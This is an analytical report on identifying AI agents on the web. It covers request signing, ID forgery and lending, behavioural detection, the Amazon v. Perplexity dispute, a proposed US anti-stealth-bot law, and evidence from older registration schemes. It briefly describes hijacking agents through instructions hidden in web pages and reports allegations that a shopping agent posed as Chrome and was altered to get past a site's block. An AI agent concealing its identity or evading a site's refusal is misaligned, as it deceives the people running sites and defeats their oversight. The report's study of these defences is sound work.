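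Because the signed text names the site, a dishonest site can't reuse the signature to impersonate the agent elsewhere. The signature expires, which limits how long a thief could reuse it on the same site. The deployer can also include a random number that the site accepts only once.

However, the signature does not identify the operator. If a deployer signs for all its customers with one key, a site cannot use the signature to tell a scammer's agent from an honest shopper's. A scammer could also register a new web address for a few dollars, publish a key there and sign every request correctly, then repeat this whenever a site blocked the address.

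| Announcement | What a site can conclude | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | What the software's author chose to write | Anyone can copy it |
| Published address range | The request passed through the deployer's machines | Old lists, shared addresses, agents on users' own computers |
| Signed request | Somebody with the deployer's private key sent it | Stolen keys, throwaway web addresses, many operators behind one key |

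### Altered, forged, reused and lent IDs

An ID like the one Chan and colleagues propose contains more than a name, so an attacker has more to tamper with. They consider that an attacker might alter an ID on its way to the reader, forge a new ID in a deployer's name, or attach a deployer's genuine ID to a different instance.

Suppose a travel company receives an ID that links to a list of past incidents. An attacker who could alter the ID in transit might remove the link. The encrypted connections that most websites already use prevent this between their two ends, but they don't help if an intermediary, such as a reseller, decrypts the ID and forwards it. If the deployer signs the ID, the company can detect tampering in either case, because any alteration makes the signature invalid.

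The deployer's signature also protects against forged IDs, but only if the travel company has the deployer's real public key. Otherwise, a forger could supply a false ID and a false key that matches it. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that a trusted third party could confirm who owns each key.

Attaching a genuine ID to another instance is harder to stop. If an attacker copies an ID from a well-behaved instance and attaches it to their own, the signature is still valid because the ID hasn't changed. Anyone checking the ID needs evidence that connects it to the instance's output. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard that binds signed claims about origin to a particular piece of content, so the claims no longer match if someone moves them to different content. Over a long interaction, each set of claims could be cryptographically linked to the next.

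Signing each request can do the same job for web traffic, but only if the signature distinguishes between instances. Each instance could have its own key, or the deployer could add the instance's identifier to the signed text, in which case the website would have to trust the deployer to add the right one.

Cryptography offers no protection when an owner lends an agent to someone else, because the agent's signatures are valid whoever is giving it instructions. An attacker can also hijack an agent without its owner's consent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. If the agent follows them, it acts for the attacker under its owner's ID. Chan and colleagues say that everyone who can read an ID should ideally be able to see when it has been compromised, but this requires someone to detect the compromise first.

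An operator can also hide the connection between an agent and the agents it starts. A deployer could sign a statement that instance B came from instance A, which would make any later change to the statement detectable. But if the operator copies A's instructions into B by hand, the deployer has no connection to record, and B looks like an agent that a person started directly. A website could refuse every agent without a recorded parent, but it would also turn away most honest agents.

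| Threat | Do signatures stop it? | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Altering an ID in transit | Yes | – |
| Forging an ID | Yes | A reliable way to find the author's key |
| Attaching a genuine ID to another instance | Only if they cover what the instance sends | A key or signed identifier for each instance |
| Lending an ID, or hijacking its holder | No | Evidence of who gave the instructions |
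| Starting an agent without a link to its parent | No | A record that the operator has no reason to create |

### How many agents declare themselves

The 2025 AI Agent Index, released in February 2026, surveyed 30 prominent agents and found that 21 did not disclose by default that they were AI. Seven published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a website could check. Nearly as many used strings resembling Chrome's, along with home or local network addresses. These figures count each product equally, regardless of how many people use it. They also cover only agents with a known maker, so they exclude any that scammers built privately.

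Traffic measurements are harder to interpret. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using an undeclared crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) when websites blocked its declared one. Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to the undeclared crawler and 20 to 25 million to the declared one, so the undeclared crawler would account for 11% to 23% of the total. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for its own. Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the accusation because it sells protection against bots, and Perplexity had an interest in denying it. Signed requests would have settled whether the declared crawler was Perplexity's, but not who sent the other requests.

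Signing is newer and less common. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and by the end of that year Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud division offered websites a way to check such signatures. A deployer has good reason to sign if websites treat its agent better for it, but a signature also makes the agent easier to exclude for websites that don't want it.

### Recognising an agent by its behaviour

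A website can look for signs that a visitor is not what it appears to be. A program that claims to be Chrome may open connections differently from the real Chrome. An agent may click at unusually regular intervals, move the pointer in straight lines or work through the night, as MJ Rathbun did. According to Chan and colleagues, puzzle CAPTCHAs have largely given way to ones that examine behaviour, such as how a visitor moves the mouse. They expect that AI systems may one day imitate human behaviour well enough to pass these too.

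In *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse*, Acien and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 93% at telling human mouse movements from realistic synthetic ones, using a single movement. The synthetic movements came from programs written to imitate people, so the result may not hold for AI agents in ordinary browsers.

Suppose a shop receives one million visits from humans and 10,000 from undeclared agents, and its detector recognises 93% of the agents. The value of an alarm depends mainly on the false-positive rate, the share of human visits that the detector wrongly flags. This rate would be 7% if the detector were equally accurate for humans and agents, but overall accuracy alone does not determine it.

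| False-positive rate | People wrongly flagged | Agents flagged | Share of flagged visits that are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 70,000 | 9,300 | 12% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,300 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9,300 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9,300 | 99% |

At 7%, about seven in eight of the visitors the shop flagged would be human. It could improve on this by combining several signs. If each sign has a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f, and the signs are independent, then after n of them have pointed to an agent:

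odds of an agent = starting odds × (d ÷ f)ⁿ

The starting odds are 1 to 100. One sign with d = 0.93 and f = 0.07 raises them to about 1 to 7.5. Three independent signs of this strength raise them to about 23 to 1, a probability of 96%. But real signs are rarely independent. People who control their computer by voice or with a screen reader may look unusual on every test designed for mouse users, so these tests would keep flagging the same people.

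Agents inside browsers create a further difficulty, because a person and an agent can share one visit. A customer may log in, ask the agent to find a kettle and then type in the delivery address. Much of this behaviour is human, and the browser, account and network address are all the customer's. The website has to work out whether the person or the agent took each action, instead of classifying the visitor as a whole, and it has less evidence for each action.

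### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon has spent more than a year trying to keep such an agent out of its store. The agent is the Assistant, an optional feature of Perplexity's Comet browser that can shop for its user. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written for Amazon to Perplexity's chief executive, gives Amazon's version of how the dispute began.

In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed itself. According to Kaba, it agreed to stop and not to send agents to Amazon again without an agreement. In August 2025, Amazon found that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser was logging in to customers' own accounts while identifying itself as Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to make the agent identify itself, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked the agent. Within 24 hours, Kaba writes, Perplexity released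 a new version of Comet that got around the block.

These are one side's allegations, but if they are accurate, Amazon could recognise the agent even when it didn't identify itself truthfully, and recognising it was of little lasting use. In the earlier choice model, the effort of evasion, c, was about a day's work by Perplexity's programmers, spread over every Comet user.

Kaba gives reasons why a shop should know when an agent is buying. An agent might miss a better price or delivery option, and security researchers had shown that attackers could hijack Comet to steal data. Amazon also has a commercial motive, since an agent that goes straight to a product bypasses the recommendations Amazon designed for human shoppers.

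Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district court granted an injunction on 9 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the injunction eight days later, before it took effect.

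The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside on 4 August 2026. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the court first had to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court decided this by tracing how data moved between the computers. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for the next step, and the user's computer carries them out on Amazon's site. Perplexity's servers therefore never communicate with Amazon's directly.

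The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. It called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It distinguished the case from the earlier *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent.

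The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity's position, welcomed the ruling as correct on both the law and the technology. It stresses that the court did not find the necessary control even though Perplexity received information about users' Amazon accounts and used it to instruct the Assistant. The distinction is narrow, because Perplexity's servers choose each step. If the same agent ran in a browser on those servers, its requests would reach Amazon directly and the result might be different, even if the user made the same request.

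The ruling is narrow in other ways too. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation, or whether a developer could be liable for its agent under other laws. Because the court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, it assessed Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far. Cooley notes that the conclusion could be different for an agent with more autonomy.

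If the user is responsible for the access, Amazon may have to take action against its own customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could sue them, and points to a footnote where the court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. He worries that such lawsuits could put people at legal risk on any site whose terms they haven't read, but he also thinks a site that has clearly refused agents has some claim to the law's support.

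In this case, unlike the scam calls described earlier, Amazon knew who the operator was because the agent was using the customer's own account. Amazon needed notice that software was doing the shopping, so that it could refuse. Better identification of operators would not have provided that. The court's answer about the user also would not help police who can't find the user behind a scam call.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon says Perplexity's own servers contradicted what it told the judges.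 The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns the path of the data, because the court based its ruling on that path.

Amazon had just started blocking another agent, Meta's Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the sites Muse could use. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse keeps those details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. Constantin observes that both of Amazon's moves rely on contract law, the route the Ninth Circuit left open, instead of hacking law.

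### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), would make some concealment illegal in itself. It defines a bot as software, including an AI agent, that accesses a website or other internet source. A stealth bot is one that does not first disclose its identity and purpose, for example by failing to send an accurate user-agent string. The bot must also disclose the proposed use of the content, such as training a model or building a search index.

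The bill would forbid anyone to deploy or direct a stealth bot in ways that could reasonably be expected to harm a website or "burden" it technically or commercially. It would also forbid anyone to intentionally disguise a bot as a human user in connection with a generative AI model or service, even if the site suffers no harm. The FTC could seek up to $53,000 for each violation, and state attorneys general could also sue. The bill does not authorise the FTC to issue regulations, so courts would have to decide what counts as a burden and how to count violations when a bot makes a million requests.

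If Amazon's account of Comet is accurate, the bill's ban on disguise might apply to it, though Perplexity could answer that a human user was present. The question that decided the Ninth Circuit case would matter less under the bill, because it covers anyone who deploys a bot, directs it, or causes someone else to deploy it. Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, adds that this wording could affect companies that hire a contractor to collect data, even if they have nothing to do with training AI.

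Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced the bill as H.R. 9915 on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to the U.S. Congress record. Brown found that this was still the last recorded action as of 23 September. The bill was still a proposal in late October, after more than 300 representatives of media companies had visited Congress to support it.

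Publishers say they can't manage visitors they can't identify. A news site that receives millions of automated requests may not know whether they come from a search engine that will send it readers, an AI company that will answer readers' questions itself, or a firm that collects articles for resale. The site can hardly negotiate a licence if it doesn't know which company is making the requests. Brown cites reporting by *Digiday* on crawlers that use ordinary browser names and home network addresses to blend in. News/Media Alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* argues that the bill would let publishers block unwanted bots and control their content, as a first step towards a working market for news.

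*Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*, from Lee's office, lists News Corp, The New York Times, Condé Nast and Reddit among the bill's supporters. Their opponents are mostly companies with assets and a public name, which are among the easier adversaries to deter with a fine. A scammer already risks prison for fraud, so a civil penalty for an inaccurate user-agent string adds little deterrence. The bill also doesn't require signed requests, so it makes a false name illegal but no easier to detect. A bot could still pass as a well-known crawler by copying its user-agent string.

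### The case for unannounced access

The bill's critics argue that some honest work depends on not being recognised. Brown gives the example of a researcher who tests whether a company charges different people different prices by sending automated requests from several places and comparing the answers. If each request identified the researcher and the purpose of the study, the company could show its fairest prices, and the results would be worthless.

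Bailey and Vartanian (2026) make the broadest case in *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots*. One of them works at the Internet Archive, whose crawlers have saved more than a trillion web pages. They describe disability advocates who tested over a million websites for accessibility, environmental researchers who may fear retaliation from the companies they study, and a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that analysed more than 31,000 financial disclosures by some 12,000 senior officials.

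The disclosure investigation shows that journalists need automated tools, but not that they need to use them anonymously. People who run archives and accessibility surveys can usually identify themselves too, as long as sites continue to admit them. Price studies and investigations of a hostile company make a stronger case for anonymity, because the subject could change its behaviour or punish the investigator.

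Bailey and Vartanian also argue that identity is a poor guide to harm. Under a similar bill in New York, a company could disclose its name, request pages 10,000 times a minute and still comply, while a journalist who sent a few requests anonymously would not. They are right that a name doesn't reduce the load on a server, but concealment can make the load harder to control. If a site limits how many requests it accepts from each visitor, a crawler can evade the limit by spreading its requests over thousands of home internet addresses, so that it looks like thousands of visitors.

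The federal bill partly allows for this. An anonymous journalist whose crawler uses a site lightly would probably not burden it, and so would break neither rule. But the bill doesn't define "burden", so a cautious newsroom may decide not to take the risk. The journalist would also lose this protection by using an AI agent that appears human, because the ban on disguise applies even when no harm is done. The New York bill covers only news sites, but it goes further by letting a publisher obtain a subpoena to unmask a crawler without showing any harm.

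There is also a constitutional objection. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people identify themselves before the post office would deliver certain political publications. Bailey and Vartanian contend that the same principle protects people who collect public information automatically. The comparison is inexact because the addressees in *Lamont* had to identify themselves to the government, while a bot's operator would have to do so to the website's owner. But the operator is sometimes investigating that owner, who then has more reason than the post office to act on the name.

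## What older registration schemes did to misuse

The AI schemes described so far have no record to judge. China published its agent standard only in June 2026, and the Estonian and American proposals are still bills. But governments and businesses have long tied online accounts, phone cards, telephone numbers, software and companies to named people.

The evidence on these older schemes is uneven. A careful study that finds no fall in misuse is evidence that a scheme failed. If nobody has looked carefully, the effect is unknown, though critics of registration often treat this as failure too.

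### Real names for online comments

In July 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify people's legal identity before letting them post. The law was a response to insults, libel and false rumours. It first covered 37 sites with more than 300,000 visitors a day, and from 2009 it covered 153 sites with more than 100,000. Most sites still displayed nicknames, so the authorities could trace a writer but readers could not. Online libel carried a sentence of up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won, about $20,000.

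In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim collected about two million posts from the political forum of a leading web portal, where people used nicknames. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect, and in the same periods a year earlier. For comparison, they did the same for a newspaper's forum that displayed real names throughout.

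| Share of posts with swear words | Before the law, 2007 | After the law, 2007 | Same periods, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum with nicknames | 5.16% | 3.71% | 5.95%, then 6.68% |
| Forum with real names | 4.66% | 4.71% | 6.88%, then 5.17% |

On the nickname forum, the share fell by 1.45 percentage points in 2007, after rising by 0.73 points in the same period of 2006. If it would otherwise have risen by the same amount, the law reduced it by about 2.2 points. This is the best evidence from any of these schemes that identification reduced misuse. But the same calculation gives an increase of about 1.8 points for the real-name forum, where the law changed almost nothing, so ordinary fluctuations may be nearly as large as the apparent effect.

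It is also unclear why the law would have worked. Most large Korean sites already verified identity at sign-up, so the law required nothing new of existing users and made them no easier to trace. If the fall was real, publicity about the law may have made people more aware that the police could find them, which would fit Tyler's conclusion that perceived risk matters more than actual risk.

The results also conflict on whose behavior changed. Cho and Kim's totals suggest that frequent posters improved most. But when they followed individuals who had used swear words before the law, those who posted only once became less likely to swear again, while heavy posters became more likely to. Some of the overall fall in swearing may therefore have come from a change in who used the forum.

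Other assessments are less favourable. Poynter (2012) relayed a report that a study by the Korean communications regulator found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%. According to Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea*, abusive commenters moved to foreign sites, which the law did not cover. *Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea* (2012) calls the policy a partial success because the public continued to support it, which is not evidence that abuse fell.

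South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the real-name rule for general websites in 2012, saying it had found no proof that the rule reduced libel or false rumours. It also rejected a separate rule for news sites at election time in *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). But identity checks remain on the message boards of public institutions. Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* reports that the court upheld them by five votes to four.

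### Phone cards in other people's names

Many governments require people to prove their identity before using a prepaid SIM card, the chip that connects a phone to a network. They hope to stop criminals from making anonymous calls, for example to extort money. When the Philippines adopted such a law, its president promised "a strong deterrence against the commission of wrongdoing", according to Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws*.

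The best-known assessment comes from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Its *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) states that there was no empirical evidence that compulsory registration directly reduces crime. This statement only describes a lack of evidence, and it comes from an industry that has to carry out the checks and opposes making them compulsory. Campaigners and journalists have repeated it so often that it can look like a finding from many studies.

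Mexico provides slightly more direct evidence. It introduced registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later. A policy assessment found no benefit for preventing, investigating or prosecuting the crimes concerned, according to a GSMA report quoted by Statewatch, a civil liberties group. Cerillion, a telecoms software company, adds that extortion rose by 40% while the rule was in force, but it might have risen even more without registration. The finding about investigations is stronger evidence that registration failed, since a register should help the police trace callers even if it deters nobody.

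Criminals could defeat the check without forging anything. Statewatch points out that they can have somebody else buy the card, and Cerillion reports extortion schemes that used up to 18 cards. Registers also go out of date. ENACT (2020), a research programme on organised crime in Africa, reported that Tanzania's law did not provide for removing subscribers as soon as they died, so criminals could use their details. These practices, like the market for verified AI accounts, give the police the real name of the wrong person.

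### Caller ID that phone companies sign

Robocalls are calls made with an automatic dialler or a recorded or artificial voice. Robocallers often spoof caller ID so that the victim sees the number of a bank or a neighbour. Since 30 June 2021, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has enforced a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which requires phone companies to vouch for the numbers their customers call from.

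The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) explains how it works. The company that puts a call on the network signs the caller's number, much as a deployer signs an agent's requests under Web Bot Auth, and adds a grade for how much it knows. An A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number. A B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it can vouch for neither. The company at the other end checks the signature and can use the grade to decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

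TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) gives the latest results from hundreds of phone companies that use its products.

| Grade | Share of all calls received | Share of those calls that were robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

A call graded C is almost five times as likely to be a robocall as one graded A. But so many calls are graded A that, by these figures, they account for about 39% of the robocalls in the table. Blocking every call graded below A would miss those robocalls and also stop many legitimate calls.

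The grade is only as reliable as the company that gives it. TransNexus found that the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. Comments to the FCC suggest they do this because they earn more when they carry more calls. One analysis cited by the FCC attributed 80% of illegal calls to 25 companies, out of nearly 11,000 in its database of providers. Identification also failed to stop a company described by consumer advocates. Investigators had repeatedly traced its scam calls, but other companies that could have cut them off kept carrying its traffic.

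Robocallers can also avoid the signature or obtain a genuine one. The signature works only on internet-based networks, so a call can lose it by crossing an older one. TNS (2026), another company that sells robocall protection, found signatures on 85% of the traffic between the largest carriers in 2025, but on only 17.5% between smaller ones. Scammers don't need to spoof a number if they have the right to use one, and according to the FCC (2025), robocallers have also got around the system through internet phone companies that have access to real numbers.

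It is hard to tell whether the system has reduced illegal calls. *Robocalls* (2026) cites research explaining why the system failed to reduce the number of these calls. According to figures relayed by ScamVerify, which sells scam detection, unwanted calls fell from 58.5 billion in 2019 to 45.9 billion in 2020, before enforcement began. There were 29.6 billion in 2025, 15.6% more than the year before. The FCC received a total of about 907,000 informal complaints from 2020 to 2024. In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes this as a significant decrease, though some people may just have stopped complaining.

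None of these totals separates spoofed calls from robocalls that used real numbers, which the signatures were not designed to stop. The FCC's 2022 review doesn't show whether the signatures reduced spoofing either, because it considered only whether the technology could authenticate caller ID, according to Mondaq (2025).

The FCC is now tightening the scheme. The *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026), from STI-GA, the body that decides which companies may sign, says that FCC enforcement and other orders led to many removals and additions in 2025. In May 2026 the FCC proposed requiring phone companies to verify the identity and ownership of the companies whose calls they accept, and to meet stricter conditions before giving an A.

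### Certificates for software

Windows warns users about programs that lack a valid signature from a verified developer. To avoid this warning, a developer has to prove its identity to a certificate authority, a company that issues signing certificates and should cancel them after misuse. The system is meant to make malware harder to spread.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, examined 3.2 million signed malicious Windows files. About 1.33 million were clearly malware, and the rest were unwanted programs such as adware. Most of the malware had a signature that did not match the file or that Windows could not recognise, often because someone had copied it from another program. These files still trigger a warning. But about 228,000 of the malware files were signed with certificates from recognised authorities,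 so they looked as trustworthy to users as legitimate software.

Attackers got code-signing certificates by stealing a developer's private key, applying in the name of a real company or inventing a company. A one-year certificate from one leading certificate authority costs $539. Zhao and colleagues found no significant relationship between an authority's prices and how many of its certificates attackers abused. Attackers who applied for certificates themselves chose one-year certificates 84% of the time, compared with 29% for legitimate software, which makes sense if they expected to lose the certificates soon.

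Attackers who signed malware often kept their certificates or obtained new ones. Certificate authorities had cancelled only 17.6% of 11,797 certificates used to sign malware. After Sectigo cancelled two certificates belonging to one group, the group obtained 16 more from it under false identities, and Sectigo eventually cancelled only seven of those. Other attackers reapplied under almost the same name, for example by replacing a capital I with a small l, which looks identical in many fonts.

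Authorities can no longer cancel some of the certificates that developers use to sign programs. If a trusted service records when a developer signed a program, the signature remains valid after the developer's certificate expires. The authority can still cancel that certificate, but Windows accepts the cancellation only if the authority signs it with its own issuing certificate. Once the issuing certificate has expired, the authority may have destroyed the key needed to sign the cancellation. Of the 9,725 abused certificates that nobody had cancelled, 39% appeared to be impossible to cancel for this reason.

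This study measures how often attackers defeat the scheme, not how much malware it prevents. Its data would not count attackers who gave up, or whose victims heeded the warning, among the scheme's successes. After 2012, more attackers began to use certificates from recognised authorities, which is some sign that the checks raised their costs. Zhao and colleagues think this may have been a response to Windows verifying signatures. If so, these attackers paid more to continue instead of stopping.

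### Companies without a known owner

Several of the fraudulent software developers hid behind shell companies, which have no real business. Shell companies can hold bank accounts or property, and criminals use them to launder money, pay bribes and evade tax. International rules therefore require governments to be able to find a company's real owner. Firms that set up companies are supposed to check their customers' identities.

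Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2013), in *Using Field Experiments in International Relations*, tested whether these firms comply. They posed as consultants, emailed nearly 3,800 firms in more than 170 jurisdictions, and asked what documents they would need to set up a company confidentially. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour*, compare the results with those of a second round ten years later.

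In the first round, 8.7% of the 7,146 approaches produced an offer that required no identification. Most firms did not reply; among those that did, the share was 22%. In the second round, 10% of about 5,400 approaches produced such an offer, although many countries had tightened their rules between the rounds. Findley and colleagues call the comparison tentative because the two rounds covered different sets of firms.

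An offender needs only one firm to break the rules. If a share q of approaches succeeds and each outcome is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At a success rate of 8.7% per email, an offender who sends 25 emails has a 90% chance of finding an anonymous company. If stricter enforcement cut the rate to 4%, the offender would need about 57 emails for the same chance. Rules that most firms follow therefore offer little protection when it takes so little effort to search for a firm that doesn't.

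Firms in countries with a reputation for secrecy were less likely than firms in the rich countries that wrote the rules to offer service without identification. A customer had to approach more than 25 firms in offshore financial centres for each offer that required no identification, compared with about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the United States, most firms ignored the emails, but more than 40% of those that answered required no identification.

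In a version with 1,639 firms, *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) randomly varied whether the email mentioned international standards, possible penalties or the importance of acting properly. Overall, none of these made firms significantly more likely to ask for certified identification. In tax havens, mentioning penalties reduced the share that asked for it from 40% to 24%, partly because fewer firms replied. This is weak evidence about real enforcement, because the emails came from customers, who cannot impose penalties.

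*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) reports that firms complied less often when the customer offered to pay extra.

These experiments measure whether firms carry out the check, but not whether doing so reduces crime. Governments have since added registers of companies' owners, with similar weaknesses. Findley and colleagues noted in 2022 that Britain's register did not require proof and listed an owner called Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven". Britain began to require identity verification in November 2025. In the United States, however, the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025 from a new duty to report their owners.

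### What decided the outcome

The table compares the five schemes on four conditions that seem to have mattered. There are too few schemes, and they differ in too many ways, to tell how much each condition contributed.

| Scheme | Did offenders have to pass the check? | Could they use someone else's identity? | Could they do without registering? | Did anyone act on the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
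| Korean real names | Only on large Korean sites | Not measured | Yes, on foreign sites | Some prosecutions |
| Mexican SIM cards | Yes, to use a new card | Yes, through another buyer | Not measured | The assessment found no benefit to investigations |
| American caller ID | Only on internet-based networks | Yes, and they could also get real numbers | Yes, about 45% of calls arrive unsigned | Some removals, but companies still carried known scam traffic |
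| Software certificates | No, users can ignore the warning | Yes, by theft or fraud | Yes, with a warning | Authorities cancelled 18% of certificates that signed malware |
| Company ownership | Only if the firm asked | Yes, through a stand-in owner | Yes, about one approach in ten | Not measured |

A required check does not stop offenders who can choose who carries it out. Robocallers went to careless phone companies, and people who wanted anonymous companies could keep writing to firms until one agreed. Malware authors seem to have done something similar. Armenia ranked among the top three countries for certificates in invented names but only 85th for legitimate software, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that certificate authorities were relying on poor local records. A scheme with many issuers is about as strict as its least careful issuer, unless somebody removes that issuer.

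Borrowed identities most weakened the schemes aimed at organised crime. Extortionists and malware authors can pay for a false identity out of their proceeds, but people who insult politicians online earn nothing from it. This may be why the only measured fall in misuse was in Korea, where many of the people posting were casual abusers whose accounts could already be traced to them.

Registration records had little value where nobody used them, and better identification would not have fixed that. So few companies were behind most illegal American calls that regulators could have investigated each one, and investigators had already traced some of the calls. In the software scheme, certificate authorities knew whom they had issued certificates to but mostly waited for others to report abuse.

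### Breaches, exclusion and other harms

A register creates a new target for thieves. Privacy International reports that a hacker advertised 1.3 billion Indonesian SIM registration records, including names, phone numbers and national identity numbers. Poynter relays a claim that hackers flooded Korean sites after the real-name law, presumably to steal identities. Such data can help criminals register under other people's names, so a breach harms the people in the register and makes the register less reliable.

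Compulsory registration also excludes people who have no identity documents. TeleGeography's *Liberty vs Security* cites a GSMA estimate that around one billion people may lack formal identification, with women and girls particularly affected. Privacy International says that the poorest people and undocumented migrants often cannot register a SIM card, and that operators may pass the cost of the checks to customers. A criminal who can pay somebody else to register may find it easier to get a SIM card than an honest person without documents.

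The Korean court thought the law discouraged people from voicing dissent. Cho and Kim found only a temporary fall in activity on the nickname forum, from 462 posts a day to 388 in the first three weeks. Posting increased over six months, but a count of posts cannot show whether people avoided certain subjects.

Enforcement can also hurt innocent people. Zhao and colleagues found that 78% of the stolen software certificates they studied were still used to sign harmless programs after the theft. If the authority cancels such a certificate, some of the real developer's customers may see warnings about safe software.

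### Where the comparison with AI fails

Older schemes often limited misuse because each new identity took effort to obtain. An extortionist with 18 SIM cards had to get 18 physical cards, and setting up a shell company takes hours or days and costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. Someone with a single AI account can start thousands of agents in minutes. Estonia's plan to allow one agent per person would limit the number of registered agents, but one agent could still contact thousands of people. Robocalls are the closest precedent, since one caller with an automatic dialler could also reach thousands.

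Software certificates are a better comparison for copying, because one stolen or fraudulent certificate can sign any number of files. Zhao and colleagues found one that had signed 2,089 pieces of malware. But Windows checks a program's signature before running it, while nobody checks who is using a downloaded AI model. Cancelling the model's registration would therefore not affect the copies people already have.

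Physical objects also help investigators. If the police find a SIM card in a suspect's pocket, the phone company's records can connect the suspect to the calls. But an AI agent's operator can rent a machine in another country and delete the agent afterwards, leaving the police only the records of the companies the agent dealt with.

The Korean results may also not carry over to AI agents because the people in Cho and Kim's study wrote their own posts. Fear of prosecution could make them choose different words. An operator may never read what an agent writes, as MJ Rathbun's operator claimed, so fear could at most persuade the operator to supervise the agent or not to run it.

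Some differences make AI easier to control. A phone company normally knows who called whom but not what they said, and a firm that sells shell companies may never learn what the buyer does with them. An AI deployer can read its customers' instructions and stop every agent on an account at once. The records of AI that runs on a deployer's service could therefore be more useful than those of any older scheme, if the deployer looks at them.

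## How the cost of evasion can be raised

Older registration schemes did worst where offenders could cheaply buy someone else's identity or find a company that checked identities carelessly. An AI scheme can't close every such route, but it can make evasion unprofitable for more people. In the earlier worked example, the offender's expected profit from evading identification was $6,500. They kept 80% of a $10,000 gain (k), spent $500 on evasion (c) and faced a 2% chance (p₂) of a $50,000 sanction (S).

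Several moderate measures together can remove that profit. Suppose that limits on unidentified agents cut k to 0.4, scarcer credentials raise c to $1,500 and shared abuse reports raise p₂ to 5%. Any one of these changes would leave the offender a profit of $2,500 or more. All three together leave nothing:

0.4 × $10,000 − $1,500 − 0.05 × $50,000 = $0

A heavier sanction by itself deters less, because the offender is so unlikely to face it. Doubling S to $100,000 would cost this offender only another $1,000 on average.

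| Term | Measure | Who must act | Maturity in December 2026 | Likely bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | Limits on unidentified agents that pay or contact people | Banks, phone companies, messaging services | Rate limits are common, agent IDs are rare | Many accounts, hired people |
| c | Credentials limited per person | Issuers, and services that accept them | In use for people, early for agents | Renting or buying a credential |
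| c | Deposits | Services | Established in some blockchain networks | Recovering the deposit and using it again |
| c | Duties on model repositories | Lawmakers, repositories | One California rule starts in January 2027 | Copies on other sites |
| c | Hardware that attests to its model | Chip makers, cloud companies, services | In use for devices, early for models | Relaying another model's output |
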